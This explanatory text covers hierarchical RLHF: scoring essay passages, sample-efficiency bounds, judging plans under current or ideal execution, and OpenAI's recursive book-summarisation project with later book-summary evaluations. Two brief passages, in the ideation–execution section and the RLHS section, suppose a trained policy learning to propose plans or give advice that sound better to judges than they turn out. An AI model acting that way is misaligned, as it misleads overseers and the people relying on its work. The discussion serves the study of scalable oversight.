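### Scoring a passage without reading the rest

The theorem treats the value of an essay as the sum of the rewards for its parts. This sum can still reflect many effects across the essay, such as repetition, contradictions and the way one argument prepares for another, as long as the person scoring each passage has read everything before it. This is because the reward $r(s, a)$ depends on the state, which is the whole draft so far. For example, a reader can mark down the fourth passage for repeating the second, or give it more points for making good use of a fact introduced in the first.

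This brings back much of the reading that splitting the essay was supposed to avoid. Suppose the original essay has 12 passages of 300 words, and a different person scores each one after reading everything before it. Together they read 19,800 words of context to score 3,600 words of new text. One person could score all the passages in order and read each word only once, but would then have read the whole essay.

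A person can judge some qualities from the passage alone, including grammar, clarity and whether it makes the assigned argument. Judging repetition and contradiction requires knowledge of the earlier text. A summary of the draft might be enough to spot a repeated argument, but it could easily omit the detail that a new passage contradicts. Parts of a program are often easier to judge separately, because a precise description of what a helper function takes in and returns may be most of the context a tester needs.

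If readers score passages without context, the theorem can still apply, but the policies learn to maximise the sum of those scores. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this sum will match how someone reading the whole essay would rate the essay.

### When does hierarchy save samples?

Each possible draft has its own sub-tasks, so context also determines how many sub-tasks there are. With UCB-VI, the bound grows with the square root of the number of sub-tasks. Suppose the short essay has ten possible arguments at each step and only 100 ways to write each one. There are then a billion possible drafts before the fourth argument, and ten billion sub-tasks at that step alone. An algorithm that learned each sub-task separately would hardly ever train on the same one twice.

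Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, show how much repetition can help. They treat two sub-tasks as equivalent if there is a one-to-one match between their states that keeps all the rewards and transition probabilities the same. For a flat learner, the regret bound they use for comparison grows with the number of states $|S|$. With repeated sub-tasks, they replace this with

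$$M\sqrt{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of states in the largest sub-task, including its exits, and $T$ is the number of different types. In a maze of 100 identical rooms, each with 25 squares and 4 exits, $|S|$ is about 2,500 but $M\sqrt{T}$ is 29. If there are four types of room, it rises to 58. The learner has to know in advance which rooms are alike.

If the earlier text made no difference, the short essay would have only ten sub-tasks, one for each argument, and the savings could be very large. But a reader could then also score a passage without its context. The theory therefore predicts the largest savings when the parts are nearly independent. Sharing one neural network across drafts could greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but the standard guarantee does not cover such networks. Yan and Lipton do point out that more specialised learners can use known similarities between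 sub-tasks.

Robert and colleagues approach the question from the other direction and prove a lower bound, a minimum number of training episodes for the kind of hierarchical algorithm they study. For a given accuracy, it grows with the larger of

$$|S_l||A_h||A|H_l^2 \quad \text{and} \quad |S_h||A_h|H_h^2$$

where $|S_l|$ and $|S_h|$ are the numbers of low-level and high-level states, $|A|$ is the number of ordinary actions and $|A_h|$ is the number of sub-goals. The corresponding expression for a flat learner is $|S||A|H^2$. The harder of the two levels sets the bound, so a decomposition that leaves nearly all the difficulty at one level may not help at all. A smaller set of possible sub-goals makes learning easier at both levels.

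The horizon terms alone give a rough idea of how much splitting the task could help. For a flat policy writing 400 words, $H^2$ is 160,000. With four passages of 100 words, the low-level term is 10,000 and the high-level term is only 16. Twenty passages of 20 words would make both terms 400, but few people would organise an essay that way, and balancing the difficulty doesn't by itself produce good goals.

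Their experiments used mazes with 4 to 1,024 rooms. The hierarchical learner had little advantage with 4 or 16 identical rooms, but its advantage grew with more rooms. Using four different room layouts made the low-level task harder, which mattered most in the smaller mazes. Drappo and colleagues found a similar pattern with rooms arranged in a path. With more than four rooms, the flat learner failed to find the goal within the time allowed, while the hierarchical learner's advantage kept growing.

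Jonsson and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of episodes their algorithm needs when both levels learn together. In the general case, this bound is lower than that of a comparable flat algorithm only if there are more than $H_l^2$ high-level states, where $H_l$ is the length of a sub-task. For passages of 100 words, that would be 10,000 states. The condition doesn't apply when rewards are sparse and sub-tasks have clear goals. In their maze tests, the hierarchical algorithm found a good policy in fewer episodes than the flat one even in small mazes, where its theoretical stopping rule took longer.

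These results are good evidence that hierarchy can greatly reduce the experience needed for training when a task contains many similar parts. They are much weaker evidence about essays, because mazes have exact goals and rewards and can contain identical rooms. Yan and Lipton ran no experiments.

### Choosing the goal function

All of these savings are relative to a particular decomposition. Yan and Lipton's algorithm learns to do nearly as well as the best hierarchical policy for the goal function it receives, which may be much worse than the best essay a flat policy could write. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric to separate the two losses. For options with fixed policies, and $t$ steps of experience,

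$$\text{total regret} = \text{regret within the hierarchy} + t\left(V^*_{\text{flat}} - V^*_{\text{hier}}\right)$$

Learning reduces the average loss within the hierarchy, but not the loss caused by using the hierarchy. If the best possible essay scores 330 and the best one made from four separate arguments scores 300, the decomposition loses 30 points per essay no matter how long training continues. Robert and colleagues identify one cause of this gap. Their system cannot switch to a better sub-goal until the low-level policy finishes the current one.

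How a sub-goal is encoded for the low-level policy also matters. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) compared ways of encoding sub-goals. One encoding, learned from estimates of the distance to a goal, captured those distances well, but low-level policies reached their sub-goals much less often with it than with an encoding suited to choosing actions. The same problem could arise in an essay. The label "road repairs" might be enough for deciding the order of the arguments, but the policy writing the passage would also need to be told which costs to discuss.

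When developers have several plausible goal functions, Yan and Lipton suggest testing them against one another. One goal function might divide the car essay by the groups affected, such as residents and shopkeepers, and another by the objections the essay has to answer. The regret bound limits the gap between the average score under a goal function and the best score that function allows. Adding the largest possible gap to the average gives an optimistic estimate of that best score. A *bandit* algorithm, which divides trials among options whose value is uncertain, can then use these estimates to choose between the goal functions.

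Suppose essays divided by group have averaged 290, with a possible shortfall of 20, while essays divided by objection have averaged 270, with a possible shortfall of 60. Adding each shortfall to its average gives estimates of 310 and 330, so the algorithm tries the second goal function again. With more trials, the possible shortfalls shrink and the algorithm settles on the better goal function.

This method can only choose from the goal functions on the list, and people have to provide enough scores to train policies under each one. Yan and Lipton leave learning new goal functions to future research. The comparison also relies on the total of the passage scores. If readers score each passage without its context, a goal function that leads to self-contained arguments may beat one that leads to arguments that build on each other, even if the second produces better essays.

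## Do people need to judge the parts, the plan or both?

Yan and Lipton don't need people to judge the plan when they have numerical scores for the passages. But reward models usually learn from comparisons, and comparing two road-repair passages doesn't indicate whether either is better than a passage about air quality.

### Why comparing passages may not be enough

Suppose the last argument in the essay could be A, about road repairs, or B, about air quality, and the low-level policies have written three drafts of each. Readers compare drafts of A with each other and drafts of B with each other, but never a draft of A with a draft of B. The scores behind their choices could be either of these:

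| | Drafts of A | Drafts of B | Better argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | B |
| Case 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | A |

Both cases produce the same pattern of choices, because under the Bradley–Terry model these depend only on the gap between two drafts. Adding the same amount $c$ to every draft of A leaves that gap unchanged:

$$(r(A_1) + c) - (r(A_2) + c) = r(A_1) - r(A_2)$$

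With enough comparisons, an algorithm can identify the best draft of A and the best draft of B, but not which of the two is better. Choosing A loses 3 points in case 1, and choosing B loses 3 points in case 2. Tossing a coin would lose 1.5 points on average in either case.

Yan and Lipton prove this in general. For any deterministic algorithm that learns a high-level policy from $N_l$ low-level comparisons, there is a task on which its loss stays the same however large $N_l$ becomes. Their proof uses a pair of cases like the ones above.

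People therefore have to compare different arguments with each other. When only one argument is left to choose, a reader could compare the best draft of argument A with the best draft of argument B. For earlier choices, an argument's value also depends on what follows it, so people have to compare whole sequences of arguments.

### When judging the passages is enough

The proposition doesn't apply if the same qualities, with the same weights, explain the value of every argument. Yan and Lipton assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

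$$r(s, a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s, a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s, a)$$

where each $\phi$ measures a feature of the text and each $\theta$ is its unknown weight. Suppose readers care about only two features, and give 2 points for each sourced figure and 1 point for each objection answered. Comparisons between drafts of A can reveal both weights, as long as the drafts differ in both features. If the best draft of A has three figures and answers one objection, it is worth 7 points. If the best draft of B has two figures and answers four objections, it is worth 8. The algorithm can work out that B is better without anyone comparing the two.

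This fails if readers also care about something that every draft of A shares and no draft of B has. For example, residents might care more about their lungs than about potholes. Comparing two road-repair drafts can't reveal that, because both have the same topic.

Yan and Lipton advise against collecting high-level feedback when the low-level comparisons already cover all the differences in features that the choice of plan can produce, because low-level feedback alone then gives a better error rate. That condition seems unlikely to hold for most essays. Two plans can differ in whether the fifth argument builds on the fourth, but two versions of the fifth passage may not differ in that respect.

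### Two ways to judge a plan

Anyone comparing two lists of arguments has to imagine the passages that would be written from them. Yan and Lipton consider two kinds of feedback that a developer could ask for. In *current-execution feedback*, people rate the plan as the low-level policies would carry it out now. In *ideal-execution feedback*, people rate it as if those policies carried out every part perfectly.

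Which plan a judge prefers can depend on whether they imagine perfect execution or consider how well the low-level policy can currently carry out each plan. Suppose one essay plan relies on an argument from traffic modelling, and another relies on the experience of a nearby town. If both were written perfectly, the modelling essay would score 90 and the town essay 80. But the low-level policy is bad at explaining models, so at present the modelling essay would score 50 and the town essay 70.

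Current-execution feedback is mentally demanding for the judge, who has to know how well the low-level policies write each kind of argument and keep up as they improve. Ideal-execution feedback removes that demand but introduces a bias. The judge prefers the modelling plan because they imagine an excellent passage, but the algorithm attributes the preference to the features of the muddled passage the policy actually writes, and may learn to reward some of them. The bias shrinks as the low-level policies improve, and Yan and Lipton show that the sum of its square over $N_h$ comparisons of plans grows no faster than $N_h/N_l$.

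Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, ask how capable a judge should assume the system is. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If judges prefer it because they assume perfect driving, but training produces an imperfect driver, the car may go over the edge. A judge who assumes too little ability teaches the car to take a needlessly long route.

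Their answer is that judges should hold whatever beliefs about the system's ability lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available comparisons. Roughly, this means judging by the ability the system will have after training, which may be better than its current ability but short of perfect. In simulations, the beliefs closest to this ideal usually gave the best results, and assuming perfect ability was often worse. A study with human participants also found that telling people different things about the system's ability significantly changed their preferences. So if a developer asks people to compare plans without saying how well the policies write, they will probably base their comparisons on different assumptions about that ability.

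### How Hier-REGIME collects both kinds of feedback

Yan and Lipton's algorithm for comparisons is Hier-REGIME, a two-level version of an existing algorithm called REGIME. It finishes training the low-level policies before it asks about plans:

1. It uses a simulator to predict the features of the text that different low-level policies would produce. It picks the pair whose difference earlier comparisons have tested least, and a person compares their passages. This happens $N_l$ times.
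2. It finds the feature weights that best explain people's choices, and then the low-level policy that scores highest in each sub-task.
3. It keeps those low-level policies fixed and picks pairs of high-level policies in the same way. People compare the resulting plans $N_h$ times.
4. It estimates the weights again and keeps the high-level policy that scores highest when the fixed low-level policies carry out its choices.

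Choosing the pairs carefully saves labels. If 50 comparisons have already shown that readers like sourced figures, the next pair should differ in something else. Fixing the low-level policies also lets the algorithm search only over plans in step 3, rather than over every combination of a plan and a way of writing it.

This order makes current-execution feedback less demanding than it first appears. The low-level policies have stopped changing by the time anyone compares plans, so the judge has to learn their strengths only once. The question put to the judge is also closer to the one Dandekar and colleagues recommend, because the low-level policies' current ability is their final ability. The drawback is that people may compare many arguments that no good plan would include.

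### How many comparisons each question needs

Yan and Lipton derive upper bounds on how far the learned policies fall short of the best hierarchical policy. Leaving out constants, the bounds are

$$\text{current execution: } N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$$

$$\text{ideal execution: } N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2}$$

When low-level feedback is enough by itself, the bound is just $N_l^{-1/2}$.

To halve the low-level term, a developer needs 4 times as many low-level comparisons with current-execution feedback and 16 times as many with ideal-execution feedback. At two and a half minutes each, 10,000 comparisons of passages take about 417 hours, 4 times as many take about 1,670 hours, and 16 times as many take about 6,670 hours.

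More comparisons of plans average out random mistakes, which is why the $N_h^{-1/2}$ term shrinks, but they don't remove the extra error, because each new comparison has the same kind of bias. Only better low-level policies reduce that bias, and those require more low-level comparisons.

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that ideal-execution feedback requires this many labels. They also depend heavily on constants, one of which grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because we learn little about the margin from a comparison that one side is almost certain to win. The rewards include the bonus for reaching a goal, which is at least 800 points in the short essay. The bounds are useful for comparing the two questions, but a developer couldn't use them to work out how many labels to buy.

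### Can people follow the instructions?

The guarantee holds only if Hier-REGIME has an accurate simulator and a list of features that covers everything readers care about. A modern reward model learns its own features, so the theory doesn't cover it. The need for a simulator is less of a problem for text, since a developer can sample passages to see what a policy tends to write.

The algorithm can add the goal-reaching bonus to numerical scores, but when labellers give comparisons instead, the bonus has to be part of their own preferences. Yan and Lipton therefore also assume that instructions can make labellers give goal-reaching as much weight as the theory requires. The bonus is so large that labellers would almost always have to prefer a dull passage that makes the road-repair argument to a brilliant one that doesn't.

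Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can adopt a rule for making comparisons. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle that collected coins and drove towards a goal. One rule favoured the clip that earned more reward, and another favoured the clip whose decisions came closer to the best possible. The two rules can favour different clips, because a vehicle may pick up coins while driving away from the goal.

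People followed either rule closely after training, or when the interface showed them the relevant calculations. Changing only the question's wording worked for some rules and settings but not others. In a follow-up experiment, people trained in one task did not consistently apply the rule in a new one, perhaps because the procedure was tiring. Putting the goal first is simpler than either rule, so readers of essays might learn it more easily, but a line in the instructions may not be enough to teach it.

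### Experiments with feedback at two levels

*Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), which came before Yan and Lipton's work, tested a different way to divide an expert's attention between levels. In imitation learning, the expert supplies correct actions for the system to copy instead of comparing its attempts. In this method, the expert first judges whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it failed, the expert gives the correct sub-goal at each high-level step. The method then goes through the attempt in order, stopping at the first wrong sub-goal. Until then, the expert also supplies the correct low-level actions wherever the system chose the right sub-goal but failed to reach it.

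For an essay, this would mean correcting the wording of the road-repair passage only if the essay needed a road-repair argument and everything before the passage was sound. Hier-REGIME instead trains the low-level policies first. Le and colleagues can start with the plan because their expert can name the right sub-goal, which also settles the choice between A and B.

The possible savings come from checking being cheaper than correcting. If a check costs 1 unit and a correction costs 1 unit per step, the cost of learning compared with a flat method is at most about

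$$\frac{H_h + H_h + H_l}{H_hH_l}$$

The terms in the numerator represent naming the sub-goals, checking each part and correcting one part. For 12 arguments of 300 words, the ratio is 324/3,600, or 9%. The ratio leaves out the work of checking each whole attempt, which both methods require. People may not be able to do that check reliably for a long essay.

Le and colleagues tested the method on mazes with 16 rooms, where the sub-goals were moves to a neighbouring room or to the target. The system succeeded in nearly all test mazes after fewer than 1,000 training episodes and needed only a fraction of the low-level labels the flat version needed. Once it had learned to cross a room, it mostly needed help with the route.

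They also tested a version in which the expert labels only the sub-goals and the low-level policies learn by trial and error. In the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the expert's sub-goals were to reach a staircase, fetch a key, return and open a door. A hierarchical learner without those labels did much worse, partly because it practised low-level skills while pursuing bad sub-goals. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) called this combination of expert labels and trial and error perhaps the most exciting result in hierarchical imitation.

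These experiments show that a little high-level guidance can greatly reduce the amount of low-level feedback needed. But they measured feedback by counting checks and labelled steps, not people's time. A computer can also easily check whether a key is in hand, while naming the one correct next argument in an essay is much harder.

More recently, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had people describe what they wanted at each level, and a language model turned these written instructions into reward code. In one task, the high-level instruction was for a simulated rescuer to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and the low-level instruction was to avoid hazards while carrying them. The hierarchical version had a separate reward for each level, while the comparison version put both instructions into a single flat reward.

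Thirty people, 15 for each of two tasks, then watched videos and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the instructions. In the rescue task, the behaviour averaged 4.64 overall with separate rewards and 3.46 with the flat reward. Nearly all of the difference came from the high-level instruction, where the ratings were 4.76 and 2.42. In a cooking task with a preferred order for chopping vegetables, the high-level ratings were 4.47 and 1.70.

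The main reason in the rescue task was that the flat reward depended only on the current situation and action, not on which type of supply the rescuer had delivered last. A reader who has the whole draft doesn't have that limitation. But in the cooking task, the language model got the flat reward right only once, even though a flat reward could have expressed the instruction. This supports asking separately about the plan and the parts, although the people in this study rated finished behaviour and their ratings weren't used for training.

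### Can people recognise a good plan before anyone carries it out?

Both of Yan and Lipton's questions assume that people can predict what a plan will produce. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 126 people and 300 maths and trivia questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question. People chose the plan they thought would help more, then tried to answer the question with one of the two, picked at random. The researchers rated each plan by how quickly and accurately people answered with it, after adjusting for differences in people's skill.

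The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one only 52% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did little better as a judge, with 59% and 56%. Individuals also weren't choosing the plan that suited them personally, because they did about as well with the one they had rejected.

People tended to prefer shorter plans, and they noticed some problems only when they tried to follow one. For a question about the sport played by the Auckland Aces, most people preferred a plan with a single web search, but that search could lead to the wrong page. The other plan used two simpler searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer. Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts with unhelpful plans and found that the usual problem was a correct step carried out badly. Feedback that assumes ideal execution would miss this problem.

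People are probably somewhat better at judging plans than these results suggest. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so some of the helpfulness ratings must have been wrong. The plans were also for questions that people had three minutes to answer, and both plans for a question were often sound. An essay plan that repeats itself or leaves out the main objection may be easier to spot.

Longer projects show a similar problem. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers spend an average of about 100 hours each carrying out ideas for research on language models. Some of the ideas came from human experts and others from an AI system. Before anyone carried them out, expert reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Reviewers of the finished projects gave those based on AI ideas 3.4 and those based on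 human ideas 4.0, although that difference could be due to chance. Across four measures, the AI's ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points, and the human ideas lost at most 0.6.

The first group of reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would work, much as ideal-execution feedback asks a judge to do. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop, because reviewers rated both sets of projects as about equally faithful to the original ideas. This suggests that a judge may overrate a plan even when competent execution is assured. The larger drop for the AI's ideas is particularly worrying, because a high-level policy trained on such judgements could learn to propose plans that sound better than they turn out.

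### Letting the judge see the result

One remedy is to carry out the plan before asking anyone to judge it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes something similar for chatbots that advise people on purchases. A person, or a model standing in for one, acts on the chatbot's advice, and another model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the buyer's needs. The evaluator gives feedback only after seeing that outcome. Because the evaluator doesn't have to predict it, the chatbot has less incentive to make people expect too much.

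Yan and Lipton leave open how AI assistance could show judges how well the low-level policies would carry out a plan. For essays, the simplest way would be to have the policies write out both plans, but judges would then have to read two whole essays for every comparison. A judge could instead read each plan with a few sample passages, chosen from the arguments that are hardest for the low-level policies to write. That would take much less reading, and it would have revealed the muddled explanation of traffic modelling.

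## What happened when a model learned to summarise books piece by piece?

Three years before Yan and Lipton's paper, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar idea with human labellers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes how they trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, which averaged over 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and a person normally has to read a book before judging a summary of it. Splitting the task avoided both problems. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of scalable oversight.

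### A tree of summaries

A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), where possible at a chapter or paragraph break. An average book gave about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in order, 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarised each group in at most 192 tokens, which produced about 20 new summaries. The program joined up to eight of those at a time, and the model condensed them into about three longer summaries, then combined these into one summary of the book. Each step usually made the text five to ten times shorter.

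A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense by itself, so the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit in its input. When it summarised the fiftieth passage, for example, it received summaries of the passages just before it, but not the passages themselves.

### Training on one summary at a time

To collect a label, Wu and colleagues picked one point in the tree and used their best model to produce all the summaries below it. A labeller then either summarised the resulting text or compared two of the model's summaries of it. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the labellers' summaries, then trained it against a reward model built from the comparisons.

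Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model was given. Above the lowest level, that text was a string of machine-written summaries. If one of them wrongly reported a character's death, an accurate summary of the string would repeat the mistake, and the labeller was supposed to approve that summary. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labellers and models consult the book when the input was confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could not take in enough text and it would have made the labellers' task harder.

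They also treated each summary as a separate episode, so no reward passed from one point in the tree to another. Suppose a gardener in a detective novel buys weedkiller in chapter three and someone dies of poisoning in chapter twenty. A summary of chapter three could reasonably leave out the weedkiller, and the labeller would see nothing wrong. The final summary then could not explain the murder, but the policy's reward for summarising chapter three would be no lower. In MAXQ's terms, the policy learned from $V$ and never from $C$, the value of what came afterwards. The nearest thing to Yan and Lipton's goal bonus was an instruction to make each summary follow smoothly from the previous ones.

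Wu and colleagues used one model at every level. Early in the project, they tried separate models for the passages and for the level above, but a single model worked better. Summarising a passage and summarising a string of summaries are nearly the same job, so the two roles probably pulled the shared weights in similar directions. This may explain why sharing worked better here, although separate weights for a searcher and a writer eventually overtake shared ones. Planning an essay and writing one of its passages are less alike than the two summarising jobs.

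The levels still interfered with each other in another way, because each round of training changed the summaries the model wrote, and those summaries were the input to the next level. The model therefore kept receiving kinds of input it had not trained on, especially late in a book and high in the tree. Nachum and colleagues had a related problem with their simulated robot, but this one was milder in one respect, because a labeller's old comparison was still correct for the text it referred to, even if the model no longer produced text like that.

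Wu and colleagues did not measure how much damage these shifts did. They noticed that more training on passages usually led to better-rated summaries one level up, so they first trained only on the opening passages of each book. They then added the summary that joined those passages, which completed the "first subtree", and finally moved on to the full tree. They moved to the next stage when the summaries looked good enough.

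### How much labelling time it saved

Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to write a summary of it. This was over 50 times as long as one of the split tasks took. In the time needed for 100,000 labels on split tasks, labellers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

Comparisons also took less time than written summaries. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took another 4, and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Labellers usually made three comparisons per reading, which brought the total to about 1.8 minutes per comparison, against 6.5 for a written summary. In a test on opening passages with a smaller model, 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written summaries. With twice as many labels, the mixture was clearly better than written summaries alone.

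The 50-fold saving slightly overstates the split method's advantage, because a person who has read a book can judge many summaries of it. If a reader compared 30 pairs after one reading, the 12 hours would come to 24 minutes per comparison. The saving is also per label, and a model may learn more from a label on a whole book than from a label on one passage. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on whole books for comparison, which they thought would probably have been infeasible with simple methods.

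### The test on 40 books

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 had seen in training. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then scored the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better.

The best model had 175 billion parameters. Over 5% of its summaries scored 6, which OpenAI says is about average for a human summary, and over 15% scored 5. Its average score was well below the human average. The large models trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly higher than one that had only imitated human summaries.

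Training on only the first subtree, which has 11 to 14 of the roughly 220 summarising tasks in a typical book, worked about as well as training on the full tree. Those tasks all come from the opening of the book and none is above the second level, but the model still coped with later chapters and higher levels. A possible reason, suggested by Wen and colleagues' work on mazes with identical rooms, is that a learner doesn't need to practise every sub-task when the sub-tasks are very similar.

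The disappointing side of this result is that labels from the rest of the tree added so little. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and its scores fell at every level. Wu and colleagues suggested several possible causes:

- They had done little tuning of the largest models, because of the cost.
- Higher-level tasks had poor input, which made the labels less reliable.
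- Only about a third of the practice tasks were passages, although passages make up most of a real tree.

None of these explains very well why additional training made the model worse, and the team could not rule out a software bug or bad luck. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that people need to judge the upper levels as well as the parts. It may only show that this attempt to train the upper levels went wrong.

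### Why the whole was worse than its parts

Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Each step can lose or distort something that the next step cannot recover.

Poor summaries at the lower levels also made the feedback at higher levels less consistent. When labellers found the input less coherent, they agreed less often about which summary of it was better. A weak low-level policy can therefore make the policy above it harder to train, even if people are willing to read everything the higher-level policy produces.

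Labellers complained most often that the model mixed up characters. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. One summary said that the crash killed her friend Mo, and then described Mo noticing her mother at a wedding. That summary scored 2. Other summaries missed the point of the book, including one of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. Many read like a list of events. More training at the top level might have fixed this in theory, but training at that level had proved difficult.

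Some mistakes came directly from splitting the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Showing the model more of the surrounding text would probably have prevented this. This would help less with a love affair that builds up through dozens of small details, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary.

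Summaries of non-fiction scored higher than summaries of fiction. The six non-fiction books, out of 40 in total, had the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th highest average scores. Non-fiction chapters may depend less on one another, and the model may also have already known more about the subjects. It did use outside knowledge. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

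### From summarising to writing

The book project only partly tests what Yan and Lipton propose, because it builds a summary from the bottom up, while they would build an essay from the top down. The upper levels of the summary tree condense whatever the lower levels produce, but never set sub-goals for them.

The project therefore had no high-level policy in Yan and Lipton's sense. A program chose the pieces by length, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether a model can learn to set good sub-goals or whether people can judge them. Wu and colleagues left learning how to divide a task as an open question. One improvement would be to have the upper levels generate questions, which would be closer to a high-level policy setting sub-goals. For example, the model could generate a question about an unfamiliar character in chapter two, and a copy given chapter one could answer it.

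Errors also spread differently, because a bad summary of one passage mainly harms the summaries built from it, while a bad plan for an essay harms every passage written to fit it. But the essay's high-level policy can change its next choice after each passage, based on the draft so far, which is not possible in the summary tree.

Summarising a book is in some ways an easier test than writing an essay. The novelist has already put the events in order and connected them, and a labeller can check each summary against a text. An essay's coherence has to come from its plan, and a labeller can't tell whether its argument is good by checking a source text. The summaries still lacked coherence, so essays made from separately judged passages may lack it too. Encouragingly, training on quick judgements of the pieces did improve the summary of the whole book, even though the training used no judgements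 of the full summary.

### The tree without the training

Later researchers mostly kept the tree and dropped the human feedback. In *hierarchical merging*, a ready-made language model follows written instructions to summarise each chunk and then merge the summaries. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with keeping one running summary and updating it after each chunk. GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books both ways, and four experienced proofreaders marked every place where a summary confused them. They marked 353 places in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones. But the running summaries contained more detail, and the proofreaders sometimes preferred them for that reason.

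The proofreaders did not read the books, so they needed only about half an hour per summary but could not tell whether a summary was true. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided the cost of paying people to read by hiring 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 new books for pleasure. These readers checked whether 3,158 claims from summaries by five models were true. The work still took about 11 hours per book and cost $40 per summary.

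The readers judged about 91% of the claims from Claude 3 Opus to be faithful to the book, and about 78% of those from both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of model seems to have mattered more than chunk size, although the study did not vary the two separately. Claude worked with chunks of up to 180,000 tokens, so it could read most of the books whole, but GPT-4 Turbo used chunks of 100,000 tokens and did no better than GPT-4 with chunks of about 2,000.

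Merging can still make invented facts worse, because each merge treats the summaries below it as true. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, addressed this by giving the model relevant passages from the original at each merge. Wu and colleagues had wanted their labellers to have similar access to the book. With two Llama 3.1 models, the best versions of the method scored higher than both plain merging and summarising as much of the document as would fit in one pass. The scores came from automatic measures rather than from people who had read the books. *NexusSum* (2025) reports gains for a more elaborate system of several cooperating agents, but these were also measured automatically rather than by readers.

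### Models that can read the whole book

Recent models can take in a whole novel at once, so books no longer have to be split. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to summarise 25 classics from the full text and, separately, from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually more complete, but for *Ulysses* and the very long *The Count of Monte Cristo*, those from memory were often judged better. The same two models judged the summaries without seeing the books, so they could have counted invented events as extra detail. A small manual check mostly matched their judgments.

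In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) matched each sentence in the summaries of 150 novels to the chapters it described, to see which parts of a book models write about. They compared nine models with Wikipedia's human-written plot summaries. The stronger models covered about as much of each book as people did. GPT-5.4 left out 17% of chapters and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, against 22% for Wikipedia. But most of the models gave extra weight to the ending, and having the full text rather than only the title made this worse. Kim and colleagues had seen the same tendency in merged summaries, whereas the labellers in 2021 had complained that the model dwelt on earlier material.

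*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of summaries by models and human writers. Three people rated each of 1,820 sets of summaries without knowing which were human. The sources included Chinese web novels, news, legal texts and scientific work, and the models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on content and faithfulness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

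This is nearly the reverse of one of the main complaints in 2021, when the summaries contained much of the important information but were incoherent. It makes supervision harder in one respect, because a reader who doesn't know the book can tell when a summary is muddled, but not when a smooth one leaves out something important. The main results pool all five kinds of text, so they don't show how large the gap is for novels alone. When Liu and colleagues commissioned a small set of new human summaries, which no model could have seen, the human lead on content and faithfulness grew for every kind of text, including novels. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

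Checking summaries of books is still difficult for both people and models. In 2024, the best automatic checker that Kim and colleagues tried, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, scored only 58 out of 100 at identifying false claims, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. *LongNovel* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on summaries of texts of up to 100,000 tokens, and still describes the task as challenging. Its human annotators agreed closely about which summaries contained errors, but their task was easier because they saw each faulty summary next to a sound one.

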